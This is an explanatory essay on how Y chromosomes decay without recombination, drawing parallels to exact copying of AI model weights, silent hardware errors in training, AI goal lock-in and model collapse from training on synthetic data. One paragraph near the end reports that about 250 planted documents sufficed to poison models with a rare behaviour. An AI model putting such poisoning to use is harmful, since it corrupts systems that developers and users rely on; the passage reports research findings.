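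The neo-Y has nevertheless grown. More than 400 of its original genes have multiplied, bringing the total to 6,448, although more than half of the extra copies are incomplete. Some gene families with many copies are active almost only in the testes and may help male fertility. Because of the extra copies, the total number of genes can hide decay among the originals. Estimates of the share of original genes that no longer work range from about a third to more than half.

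Two related flies have neo-Y chromosomes of other ages, as Bachtrog's 2013 review describes.

| Species | Age of the neo-Y (million years) | Genes at the start | State now |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D. albomicans* | under 0.1 | almost 5,000 | under 2% broken, about 30% less active than on the neo-X |
| *D. miranda* | 1 to 1.75 | about 3,000 | a third to more than half broken, about half less active |
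| *D. pseudoobscura* | about 15 | about 3,000 | little more than a dozen left |

In *Accelerated pseudogenization on the neo-X chromosome in Drosophila miranda*, Nozawa, Onizuka and colleagues (2016) found that genes on the neo-X lose their function much less often than those on the neo-Y, but apparently more often than those on the matching ordinary chromosome in a related species. Comparing the neo-Y with the neo-X therefore slightly understates the damage on the neo-Y.

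### Other processes that damage a clonal chromosome

On a Y chromosome, the ratchet clicks when the last males whose Y has the fewest harmful mutations have no sons, or only sons whose Y has a new harmful mutation. Three other processes can degrade a chromosome that doesn't recombine, and all of them probably act on the Y at once.

The first is background selection, in which severe mutations make it easier for mild ones to spread. A Y with a severe mutation soon disappears, so only Y chromosomes without one leave lasting descendants. Bachtrog (2008), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Processes Underlying Y Chromosome Degeneration*, simulated 10,000 Y chromosomes with 2,000 genes, in which severe mutations left only 5 per cent of the chromosomes as long-term ancestors, giving an effective population size of about 500. In a population of 500, a mutation that costs 0.15 per cent in fitness becomes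 fixed about 43 per cent as often as a harmless one, whereas in a population of 10,000 it practically never does. The severe mutations themselves do not accumulate, which distinguishes this process from the ratchet.

In hitchhiking, a beneficial mutation carries harmful ones with it. If a mutation that raises fitness by 6 per cent arises on a Y with one harmful mutation that lowers it by 3.5 per cent, the chromosome has a net advantage of about 2.3 per cent. If that chromosome spreads to every male, so does the harmful mutation. With two such harmful mutations, the chromosome would be less fit than a Y with none of these mutations, and the beneficial mutation would usually be lost. On the X, recombination can separate beneficial mutations from harmful ones.

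Mobile DNA consists of sequences that copy themselves into new places in the genome, sometimes into the middle of a gene. *Phased Assembly of Neo-Sex Chromosomes Reveals Extensive Y Degeneration* gives two reasons why it builds up where recombination stops. First, selection against each insertion is weaker there. Second, copies at different positions less often pair by mistake and cause the harmful rearrangements that help selection remove them from recombining chromosomes. Mobile DNA and other repeats make up more than half of the sequence that *D. miranda*'s neo-Y inherited from the fused chromosome.

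The evidence from *D. miranda* supports both the ratchet and hitchhiking. In *Muller's Ratchet and the Degeneration of the Drosophila miranda Neo-Y Chromosome*, Kaiser and Charlesworth concluded from estimates of mutation rates and of the harm done by broken genes that the ratchet can largely explain the loss of about half the genes in 1.75 million years. But the neo-Y also varies about 30 times less between individuals than is typical for the species, which Bachtrog and colleagues attribute to a beneficial mutation that swept through the population a few thousand years ago. Background selection also reduces variation, so low variation alone does not establish that a sweep occurred. Neo-Y genes with male functions provide better evidence for hitchhiking, because their proteins show faster adaptive change. However, one recent sweep cannot account for more than a million years of decay, and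 nobody has measured how many genes each process destroyed.

### When the ratchet matters most

The ratchet should be fastest on a young Y, because it has the most working genes for harmful mutations to hit. In Bachtrog's 2008 model, each gene gets an average of 5 harmful mutations per 100,000 generations, so a Y with 2,000 genes gets 0.1 per generation (U = 0.1). Each mutation reduces fitness by 1.5 per cent, and each click of the ratchet breaks one gene. The table applies the formula for the size of the least-loaded class to her population of 10,000 Y chromosomes.

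| Working genes | U | Expected least-loaded class (n₀) | n₀ × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 13 | 0.2 |
| 1,500 | 0.075 | 67 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 357 | 5 |
| 500 | 0.025 | 1,889 | 28 |

The ratchet breaks genes until too few are left to keep it turning, as in Schoenmeyr and Wilke's model. By then, n₀ × s has risen well above 1. In one set of simulations, the ratchet practically stopped at about 500 genes, and it hardly turned at all in populations of a million. Background selection also weakens as genes are lost. In one example with 1,000 genes left, the effective population size rises to about 2,200, and mildly harmful mutations become fixed less than 1 per cent as often as harmless ones.

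Hitchhiking lasts longer than the ratchet. About 22 per cent of Y chromosomes with 2,000 genes carry at most one mutation that reduces fitness by 3.5 per cent, compared with 58 per cent of those with 1,000 genes, so most beneficial mutations on the larger Y arise alongside two or more harmful ones. Only half as many beneficial mutations arise on the smaller Y, but more of them can spread. Hitchhiking should therefore be strongest on a Y of intermediate age. It is also more effective in large populations, where the ratchet is weakest.

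These results depend on the harm per mutation. If each mutation reduced fitness by 0.5 per cent, the class with the fewest mutations would have only 67 members at 500 genes, and the ratchet would continue. The predicted speed is also uncertain. For a Y with 2,000 genes, *Can a Y Chromosome Degenerate in an Evolutionary Instant?* cites about 30 million generations to lose more than 90 per cent of them, while *How did the guppy Y chromosome evolve?* cites about 5 million under one set of assumptions.

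Bachtrog also applied the model to mammals. If the whole Y had stopped recombining at once 300 million years ago, the ratchet would have caused about 60 per cent of the decay and hitchhiking the rest. Because recombination actually stopped in steps, fewer genes were exposed at a time, and hitchhiking's share rises to almost 75 per cent. The model predicts about 70 surviving genes today, close to the 78 on the human Y, but most of the 78 are copies within gene families, and the 70 includes only survivors of the original set. The model therefore probably underestimates how much the Y has lost.

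### Silencing before damage

In all these accounts, genes on the Y first accumulate damage, and cells may then stop using them. *Sex Chromosome Degeneration by Regulatory Evolution* (Lenormand, Fyon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the reverse order. Each copy of a gene has a control sequence beside it that sets how actively the cell uses that copy. Once the X and the Y stop recombining, their control sequences can diverge by chance.

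If the Y copy of a gene becomes slightly less active than the X copy, harmful mutations in the Y copy do less damage, so selection removes fewer of them. As these mutations build up, males do better using the Y copy even less, so selection favours a weaker control sequence. This feedback ends with a silent, broken gene on the Y. The same process cannot permanently silence the X copy, because females with two silent copies would have no working gene. Meanwhile, genes on other chromosomes adjust the X copy's activity so that males still make enough of the protein.

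In the simulations, this process destroyed even a single gene on the Y, where the ratchet has almost no effect. With 50 genes, decay was 23 to 36 times slower if the control sequences could not evolve. The process slows in larger populations, but less than the ratchet does. It could therefore explain decay in large populations and in small non-recombining regions, which the older theory explains poorly.

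*D. albomicans* fits this order: about 30 per cent of its neo-Y genes are less active than their neo-X counterparts, but under 2 per cent are broken. The new theory predicts this early silencing, but the silencing doesn't prove the theory, because mobile DNA can also silence nearby genes as it spreads, and the ratchet can damage control sequences as well as genes. Lenormand and colleagues say that the two processes can act together, and in their simulations larger regions decayed faster.

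The theory may also explain why recombination doesn't return. In *Can mechanistic constraints on recombination reestablishment explain the long-term maintenance*, Lenormand and Roze (2024) argue that even if recombination returned only very rarely, it would prevent decay, because males with a repaired Y would have a large advantage. In *Y recombination arrest and degeneration in the absence of sexual dimorphism*, they propose that the adjusted gene activity stops the chromosomes from recombining, because once males and females regulate the genes differently, a control sequence that suits one sex can harm the other.

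A 2025 paper, *An Extension of Muller's Sheltering Hypothesis*, revisits Muller's idea that a broken gene on a male's Y is sheltered from selection because he usually has a working copy on his X. This protection is imperfect because the X mutates too. *How did the guppy Y chromosome evolve?* notes that models which allow mutations on the X predict slower decay of the Y, presumably because a male whose X copy is broken needs the one on his Y.

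### Why the decay slows

If the human Y had lost genes at a constant rate over the past 200 to 300 million years, that rate would be 2 or 3 genes per million years, and the last 16 would disappear within about 8 million years. Some researchers have forecast that the Y will lose all its genes in as little as 5 million years. The Y of the rhesus macaque, a monkey whose line split from ours about 30 million years ago, still has all 16 of these genes, which is strong evidence against this forecast.

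If the Y had lost genes at a constant rate, each line would have lost 60 to 90 since the split, far more than either had left. Even if the Y had lost a constant percentage of its remaining genes per million years, the macaque would have had less than a 1 in 300 chance of keeping all 16. The decay must therefore have slowed sharply before the two lines split.

Besides the fall in U, another reason is that the remaining genes matter more, as in old endosymbionts. *Sex chromosome-to-autosome transposition events counter Y-chromosome gene loss in mammals* reports that 36 of the original genes survive on the Y in at least some of the eight mammals studied. Most control the activity of other genes or protein production, and they seem to be unusually sensitive to dose, so a male with only the X copy would probably be at a disadvantage. Selection on such genes is strong enough to resist drift.

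The white campion, a plant, has a Y chromosome about 10 million years old, and Bachtrog's 2013 review reports that over 80 per cent of its Y genes may still work. Pollen uses many of its genes, and a pollen grain with a Y has no X to cover for a broken copy, so selection can act against that copy. Animal sperm use very few of their genes, so they expose fewer broken copies to selection.

Y genes have not been stable in all primates. Mutations have disabled 4 of the 16 genes in chimpanzees, and *Evolutionary and biomedical insights from a marmoset diploid genome assembly* reports that several old Y genes have disappeared or stopped working in marmosets.

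### Repair within palindromes

Many of the repeated genes on the human Y lie in palindromes, long stretches of DNA whose two halves, or arms, are nearly identical but run in opposite directions. The arms can pair, so gene conversion and selection can restore a broken gene from the copy on the other arm, as happens between the Amazon molly's two sets of chromosomes. The human Y has eight palindromes covering 5.5 million letters. Their arms are at least 99.9 per cent identical, a sign of frequent conversion. In models and simulations, conversion between the arms can slow the Y's decay.

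Palindromes cannot explain why the 16 single-copy genes survive, since those genes have no second copy on the Y to serve as a template for repair. The chimpanzee Y has 19 palindromes and has lost four of those 16 genes, while the macaque Y has only three short palindromes and has lost none. Three of the nine human gene families are also broken or missing in chimpanzees, so repeats do not guarantee survival. Pairing between repeats can also delete the DNA between them, which causes some cases of male infertility.

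### A decaying chromosome in a sexual species

The Y chromosome decays even though the species' other chromosomes recombine. Those chromosomes can limit the harm, because the X often has a working copy of a gene that has decayed on the Y, and genes can move from the sex chromosomes to non-sex chromosomes.

When Lenormand and colleagues simulated a Y chromosome with 500 genes and held gene regulation fixed, average male fitness fell to around 10⁻¹⁷, which would mean extinction. When regulation could evolve, male fitness still fell by 85 per cent for a time, but recovered as the damaged Y copies were silenced.

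A species can also lose its Y. Most nematode worms have no Y, and their males have a single X. The loss is harmless only if another mechanism already determines sex and any essential male genes have moved elsewhere. In many cold-blooded vertebrates, a different chromosome has become the Y. *Evolutionary interaction between W/Y chromosome and transposable elements* describes a simulation in which the growing load on the old Y drives this replacement. The new Y starts with a nearly full set of working genes, and the ratchet can begin again once it stops recombining.

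## Exact copies of AI model weights

An AI model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, are stored in ordinary computer files. People who copy a model usually have the original, so a program can check the copy against it. Without checks, errors would build up over repeated copying, much as they do in a clonal genome, but routine checks prevent this. A father has no stored original to compare with the Y chromosome he passes to his son. Errors that arise while a model is being trained are harder to catch than copying errors because no correct version exists yet.

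### Fingerprints and master copies

Computers often store each weight as 16 bits (0s or 1s). At that size, a model with a trillion weights has 16 trillion bits. To copy the model, computers read the bits from one disk, send them over a network and write them to another disk, and a fault at any step can flip a bit. Disks and networks automatically detect and correct most of these errors.

A program can detect the remaining copying errors by comparing the hashes of the original and the copy. A hash is a short number calculated from the whole file. A crude one would be the sum of the numbers in the file. If 4, 7, 1 arrives as 4, 5, 1, the sum falls from 12 to 10, which reveals the error. But two errors can cancel, as in 5, 6, 1, where the sum is still 12. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, mixes the data so thoroughly that flipping one bit of the file changes about half of the hash's 256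 bits. The chance that a damaged file still has the right hash is about 1 in 10^77.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and agencies from four other countries, is a guide for organisations that run AI systems built by others. It recommends making a hash and an encrypted copy of every release of a model, and keeping the copies in a tamper-proof archive and the hashes in a separate vault. It also recommends checking the files before and during use, and being able to return quickly to the "last known good state" if something goes wrong.

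A published hash alone does not protect against an attacker who can replace both it and the model. Google (2025) warns that tampering is a particular risk for AI models because nobody can inspect the weights and see what has changed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared standard for detecting tampering. The publisher lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the list is genuine and that the files match it. NVIDIA signs every model version in its online catalogue this way.

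Developers also have reasons to keep old master copies. Anthropic promises in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The promise does not cover how the company stores or checks the files. The NSA's guide is advice, so it does not show how many organisations follow it.

### A chain of unchecked copies

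Suppose one flipped bit per 10^16 bits copied escapes every check in the disks and networks. This rate is illustrative, not measured. A file of 16 trillion bits then gains an average of 0.0016 flipped bits each time someone copies it, so about one copy in 625 gains a new error.

Copies made directly from the same intact master average 0.0016 flips each, however many are made. If each copy is instead made from the previous one, the flips add up, and after 1,000 generations the file has an average of 1.6 flips and a 20 per cent chance of having none.

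Suppose 1,000 separate chains start from the same master, and nobody selects among them. After t generations, the expected number of files without a flip is 1,000 × e^(−0.0016t). This number falls to one after about 4,300 generations, when the average file has about seven flips. The last intact file disappears after about 4,700 generations on average.

Intact files disappear faster if the chains are not separate. If each of the 1,000 files in a new generation is a copy of a randomly chosen file from the previous generation, genetic drift also removes intact files, and the last intact file disappears after an average of about 1,400 generations.

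### Checking, copying again and voting

A fingerprint check removes almost all of this damage. The program calculates a fingerprint (a hash) of each new copy and compares it with the master's. If the two differ, it deletes the copy and makes another. At the assumed rate this happens once in 625 copies, so the extra work is negligible. Copies can be made from other copies, and even a long chain stays exact as long as each copy has to match the master's fingerprint. A new fingerprint calculated from a damaged file would not reveal the damage, because later exact copies of that file would match it.

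If errors are more common, it helps to hash the file in pieces. With one flip per 10^12 bits, a copy of the whole file would have an average of 16 flips, and only about one copy in nine million would be perfect. If the file were cut into 16,000 pieces, each piece would have a 99.9 per cent chance of arriving intact, and the program would have to copy only about 16 of them again.

In Haigh's model, a check sets s = 1, the strongest possible selection against every flip, because a copy with any error leaves no descendants. With U = 0.0016 and 1,000 files, the class with the fewest errors has about 998 members, and the ratchet has practically no chance of clicking.

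If both the master and its fingerprint are lost, several damaged copies may still be enough to rebuild the file by majority vote. At each position, a program compares the bits in all the copies and keeps the most common value.

After 1,000 unchecked generations, a bit has a 1 in 10^13 chance of being wrong in one chain. A majority vote among three separate chains is wrong at a position only if at least two of them have a flip there. The chance of that is about 3 in 10^26. Over all 16 trillion positions, the expected number of wrong bits after the vote is about 5 × 10^-13. Even after 500 million generations, when each file would have some 800,000 flips, the rebuilt file would average 0.12 wrong bits.

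| How the copies are made | Average flips per file after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| Each from the master, unchecked | 0.0016 |
| Each from the previous copy, unchecked | 1.6 |
| Each from the previous copy, checked against the master's fingerprint | practically 0 |
| Three unchecked chains, followed by a vote | about 5 × 10^−13 |

Voting resembles recombination in that it builds an intact file from parts of damaged ones, but it does not also produce a doubly damaged version for selection to remove. It needs at least three copies, because comparing two shows where they differ but not which one is right. Gene conversion in the Amazon molly has the same problem.

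Voting fails when most of the copies have inherited the same error. Suppose a bit flips in generation 100 of a chain, and three new chains branch off in generation 200. All three inherit the flip, so a vote among them is unanimous and wrong. If only two of the three copies descend from the damaged file, the vote still picks the wrong bit and overwrites the correct one in the third copy. Similarly, recombination can't restore the original version of a gene once every member of the population carries the mutation.

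The most recent common ancestor of the 1,000 files copied at random is typically about 2,000 generations back, and all of them inherit its flips. Another flip spreads to all the files about every 625 generations. A vote is therefore safest among copies that separated soon after the master. If the master's fingerprint survives, it would still reveal an inherited flip, but repairing the flip requires an intact copy of that part of the file.

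### Silent data corruption

Measured error rates vary widely with the hardware. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists typical shares of wrong bits. For data-centre memory with built-in error correction, the range is 1 in 10^12 to 1 in 10^11, which would mean 16 to 160 wrong bits in the 16-trillion-bit file. For the fast memory on a chip at normal voltage, it is 1 in 10^10 to 1 in 10^8. These rates are for errors in memory, many of which a check would catch, so they cannot directly replace the assumed copying rate, but they do show that a copy can still pick up errors after it has passed a check.

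A bit flip in the memory of a running model usually disappears when someone reloads the weights from the file, just as a person's children do not inherit a mutation in a skin cell. Later copies inherit the error only if someone saves the damaged weights and copies from them.

Some chips also calculate wrongly without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays. At that rate, about 16 chips in a training cluster of 16,000 would be faulty. Because the rate counts faulty devices, it doesn't show how many errors occur per copy. Many of these faults come from defects in the silicon and appear only at certain temperatures or voltages or with certain data, and some chips develop them after months of use. Meta's slower testing system takes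 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines.

A faulty chip is a minor problem when it copies a file. If it miscalculates the hash, the most likely result is a false alarm and a needless second copy. But during training the chip calculates new weights, and there is no master copy to check them against. An error can end up in the finished model, and copies that match the model's hash will preserve it. The same can happen in any process that makes new weights, including training on another model's output or a program rewriting its own weights.

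Such errors can be hard to notice. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), they can move a model's weights away from their correct values while its training loss, which measures its prediction errors, stays much the same. Other faults cause sudden jumps in the loss or produce NaN ("not a number") values, which can spread through the cluster and stop the training.

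In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults while training two small models. Faults in the calculations that decide which earlier words the model attends to had lasting effects. The damage from faults in the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, depended mostly on the size of the numbers involved. Repeating the most vulnerable calculations and monitoring the others kept training close to normal and added 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time.

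Repeating a calculation gives a second result to check against the first, much as a second copy of a file does. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, recalculated the latest training step whenever the weight updates looked suspicious, which largely undid the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Meta describes using spare machines to repeat some steps and halting training if the results differ. These checks are weaker than a fingerprint because they cover only some steps or only errors that look unusual.

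### Would selection notice a flipped bit?

The effect of a flip depends mainly on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for a number's sign, five for its exponent, which sets its scale, and ten for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes a typical weight by at most 0.1 per cent, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into three language models on 13 kinds of task and found that, in this format, the severity of the damage depended largely on certain exponent bits. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports the same pattern for faults that occur as instructions run. Flips in the lowest bits of 32-bit values were almost harmless, flips in the middle bits mostly caused errors the system could detect, and the two highest bits were the most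 sensitive.

Models can often tolerate many flips. In one test in *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits in the main weights of a model with 125 million weights, or about 200,000 bits. In 500 trials with different random flips, the model failed badly in 26 (5.2 per cent) and stayed close to normal in most of the others. Some of the failures could be reproduced with a single flip. At the assumed rate of copying errors, a chain would need 3 trillion copies to reach the same share of flipped bits.

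Wen and colleagues found that with few bit flips, models' flawed answers were mostly fluent but contained faulty reasoning, while with many, the models produced meaningless strings. In programming tasks the change was abrupt, and above one flip per billion bits all the flawed answers were meaningless. The results at the lowest rates are weaker evidence of what flips do, because a model of 7 billion 16-bit weights would have an average of only 0.1 flips at one per 10^12 bits. Many of the flawed answers at these rates may be mistakes that the undamaged model would also have made.

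Selecting copies by test score would therefore remove the rare ruinous flips but miss most of the others. If a model answers 80 per cent of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance typically moves its score by about 1.3 points. Detecting a loss of 0.1 points between two models would take more than a million questions for each if their answers were independent. Asking both models the same questions would reduce that number, but a flip in the last digit bit of one weight might not change any answers. In an unchecked lineage, such flips could accumulate almost as freely as harmless mutations, with little effect until there were a great many. A fingerprint detects all of them because it does not depend on how a flip affects the model.

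### Could error correction keep an AI's goals fixed?

If people can keep a file exact indefinitely, they might also be able to fix the goals of an AI system, as Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Human institutions change partly because their members die and successors interpret the rules differently. With AGI, an institution could store a wide range of complex values digitally, in a system able to act on them. Error correction would keep the stored values exact, and copies in many places would protect them against fires, wars and other local disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could be extremely stable, and that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt it.

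Suppose three sites each keep a copy of the 16-trillion-bit file, and once a year they replace all three with the result of a bit-by-bit majority vote. If each copy gains flips at the assumed rate of 1 per 10^16 bits a year, the chance that any bit is wrong after a billion years is about one in two billion. This assumes that flips at different sites are independent. A software bug that affects every site, or an attacker with access to all three, could change all the copies in the same way.

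An exact file does not guarantee unchanged goals, though. The argument is simplest if a system's goals are in a separate file that stays fixed while the system learns. Today's language models have no such file. Whatever goals they have are spread through the same weights as their knowledge, and further training changes both. An institution could instead freeze the whole model, or keep the original and use it to judge its successors. A frozen model would still face situations nobody had tested it in, and its judgement of a much more capable successor might be wrong.

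In *The Control Problem*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggested that an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals match what people want, could design a successor with enough error correction to stay uncorrupted almost indefinitely. A critic replied that error-correcting codes cannot do this across all the levels at which a system operates. This is right in that a code protects only the bits it covers, not how a system interprets them or what its actions do to the world. But the objection does not refute the narrower claim that the bits themselves can last. The case for lock-in is strong for stored information but much less certain for behaviour.

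### Kowald's self-replicating probes

Copying also needs working hardware, which can deteriorate even if its instructions remain perfect. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, uses this to explain why we have never found alien machines in the solar system. A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them on. Even at 1 per cent of the speed of light, such probes could spread across the galaxy in a few million years.

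Kowald proposes that the probes break down first. Each probe makes the tools that make the next probe, and small inaccuracies in cutting, welding and measuring add up. He writes that this can happen "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. In his illustrative model, each generation works 5 per cent less well than the last, and replication stops after 45 generations, when performance falls to a tenth of the original. Each replication also takes longer, from 500 years at first to almost 15,000 by the 40th generation. With stars 5 light years apart, the probes can never spread further than 225 light years.

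The model has no selection, because every probe in a generation is equally worn. If some copies were perfect and others flawed, the perfect ones could sustain the lineage. For example, if each probe built three copies and half of all copies were perfect, each perfect probe would leave an average of 1.5 perfect successors, so the least-loaded class would grow.

The errors might also level off without selection. Kowald takes the idea from ribosomes, which build all of a cell's proteins, including those of new ribosomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a stable level, because each new one is still built from the instructions in the DNA. If each new machine has an error of 1 per cent plus half its builder's error, the error rises from 1 per cent and levels off at 2 per cent. If it had 1.1 times its builder's error instead of half, the error would grow without limit.

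Kowald accepts that a probe could avoid this breakdown, but claims that nobody would build one. He argues that more accurate manufacturing needs more checks and equipment, which slows replication, and that engineers who live for at most a few thousand years would prefer quick results from nearby stars. This argument about motives would have to hold for every civilisation that ever built such probes. People who wanted to fix an institution's goals for millions of years would have a reason to accept slower replication in return for machines that do not deteriorate.

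## AI models trained on the output of earlier models

Developers often train a new AI model on text that an earlier model wrote. The child model has its own weights, so comparing hashes cannot show whether it has inherited all of its parent's abilities. It learns from a finite sample of the parent's output. If the parent mentions a fact in one text out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. With 10,000 texts, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. The facts that remain appear at slightly different frequencies than in the parent's output, and the next child learns from a sample of that altered output.

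### The collapse experiments of 2024

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They described model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the previous one's output and the variety of the original data gradually disappears. Rare content goes first, and the output may eventually have little in common with the original data.

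Even an ideal child model, which reproduces the frequencies in its training sample exactly, loses items by chance. Without more original data, later generations cannot relearn a lost item, and eventually only one item is left. Each item's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency. In the same way, randomly copied files all end up descending from one of the original files. Real models have two more sources of error. The network may be unable to represent the data accurately, and training may not find the best version of the network.

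To test this, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of real text. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the collection, the next model trained on those continuations, and so on. When prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later generations mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have written. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

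Both chance and the method of generating text caused these losses. The models used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so they would have left out unusual text even in an unlimited sample. Only the losses due to sampling resemble genetic drift.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In the main experiment, each generation's output replaced all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million weights on simple children's stories. When new output replaced the earlier data, each generation was worse than the last at predicting stories kept out of training, but when the data accumulated, later models did as well as the first or better.

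Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore gave some models equally large training sets of only synthetic stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple mathematical model shows why the original data help. In it, each generation fits a straight line to noisy data produced by the previous line. If new data replace old data, each generation adds one unit of squared error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 units. If data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the training set in generation i, and its noise adds about 1/i² units, so the total never exceeds about 1.6. In the setting with large but entirely synthetic training sets, generation i adds 1/i units, so the total is about 5 after 100 generations and keeps growing.

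In an experiment with images of faces, models trained on accumulated data still varied the main features but apparently stopped producing details such as glasses. Their error also rose with each generation, although much more slowly than with replacement.

### Collapse as genetic drift

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), a preprint by a biologist at Imperial College London, uses population genetics to calculate how much variety a lineage of models keeps. In its basic model, a parent's knowledge is a list of items, such as facts, skills or ways of behaving, each with a frequency. The child gets n samples from the parent and adopts the frequencies in those samples. This is the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before.

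He measures diversity as H, the chance that two items drawn at random from a model's output are different. When we draw two items from the child, there is a 1/n chance that both come from the same training sample, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two items from the parent. Each generation therefore keeps a fraction 1 − 1/n of the diversity on average, and after t generations it is

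H_t = H0(1 − 1/n)^t.

With 200 samples per generation, a lineage loses 0.5% of its remaining diversity each generation and has lost half its diversity after 138 generations. With two million samples, losing half would take 1.4 million generations.

Now suppose that developers add m verified real samples to each generation's training set, from a source that never changes. Some pairs of items then come from two real samples or from one real and one inherited sample, and these pairs are on average as diverse as the real data. Diversity no longer falls to zero. It settles at

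H* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²),

where H* is the diversity of the real data. For n = 200 and m = 10, this is 4,090/4,300 of H*, or about 95 per cent.

Ten real samples are nearly 5 per cent of that training set, but they would also preserve 95 per cent of the diversity in a training set of two million, so what matters is the number of real samples rather than their percentage. Real data is a smaller share of a larger training set, but the loss of diversity to chance falls in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. As long as real samples are a small minority, the formula is close to 2m/(2m + 1), which does not contain n. Conservation biologists have a similar rule, that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from losing too much of its variation.

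| Real samples per generation (m) | Diversity kept, n = 200 | Diversity kept, n = 2,000,000 | Chance that an item with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 is among the real samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

A lineage reaches these levels in the long run, and it takes longer with a larger training set. With ten real samples per generation, the gap between current and final diversity shrinks by about 10 per cent per generation if n is 200, but by only 0.001 per cent if n is two million. A lineage with two million samples and no real data would still have 99.9995 per cent of its diversity after ten generations. Gilestro's conclusion that only the count matters therefore holds for lineages with very many generations or small samples.

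This also helps to interpret the thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which argues that larger samples cannot prevent collapse when synthetic data replace all real data, but that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome. In Gilestro's model, larger samples only delay the loss of diversity. One per cent of a million samples is 10,000 real ones, a thousand times the number needed to keep 95 per cent of the diversity.

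### What a rare item needs

A lineage can lose rare items and still have high overall diversity, because an item with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 contributes almost nothing to H. With ten real samples per generation, it would appear in those samples only about once in 1,000 generations, so a lineage could keep 95 per cent of its diversity and still lack most such items most of the time.

An item with frequency p has a chance of 1 − e^(−mp) of appearing among m real samples. With 10,000 real samples, an item with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a given generation. Raising that to 95 per cent would take about 30,000 real samples. Even then, a single copy among many inherited samples may be lost again in the next generation.

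Concentrating a limited number of real samples on one topic preserves more of that topic's rare items. In one of Gilestro's simulations, 1,000 items belonged to ten topics. Spreading the real samples over all the topics preserved 7 per cent of the rare items, while using them all on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items. Developers who know which rare skill they want to protect can therefore do so with far fewer examples, but the other topics get no real samples.

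Gilestro sees the same rule in work on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. About 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the larger models trained on twenty times as much data. The parallel is suggestive, but an ordinary rare fact may need more copies, because a planted behaviour is a response to something that hardly occurs elsewhere in the data, so few other examples conflict with it.

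Trained networks only roughly follow the formulas. Gilestro's text-like sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen, which slowed the collapse but also introduced false items. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster. It started with 30 kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and after 15 generations without real data it drew only one. With about 10 per cent real data, it kept all 30.

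Changing how models learn can reduce such biases. *ForTIFAI* (2025) modifies the usual training loss and reports less collapse in language models, image generators and simple statistical models, with no drop in overall performance. A better loss cannot supply information missing from the training sample, however, so models still need real data.

### Merging as recombination

In biology, one lineage can supply what another has lost. The nearest equivalent for AI models is model merging, in which developers combine the weights of several models into one, usually by averaging them. Gilestro tested this with copies of one language model, each trained on a different kind of task. The training left the original weights unchanged and stored each copy's new skill in an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

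Versions of a 500-million-weight model that specialised in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic were merged. The merged model answered 65 per cent of all questions correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the best specialist, and was competent at all three tasks. This resembles the benefit of sex that Muller described in 1932.

But averaging dilutes changes, whereas recombination passes on each gene intact or not at all. When four models are averaged and only one has a skill, the child inherits the weight changes behind that skill at a quarter of their strength. Victorian critics of Darwin raised the same problem, arguing that if offspring were averages of their parents, a rare improvement would halve at every cross. On harder tasks, with a model of 7 billion weights, the average did no better than the best specialist, at 41 per cent. A system that kept all the specialists and sent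 each question to the right one reached 50 per cent.

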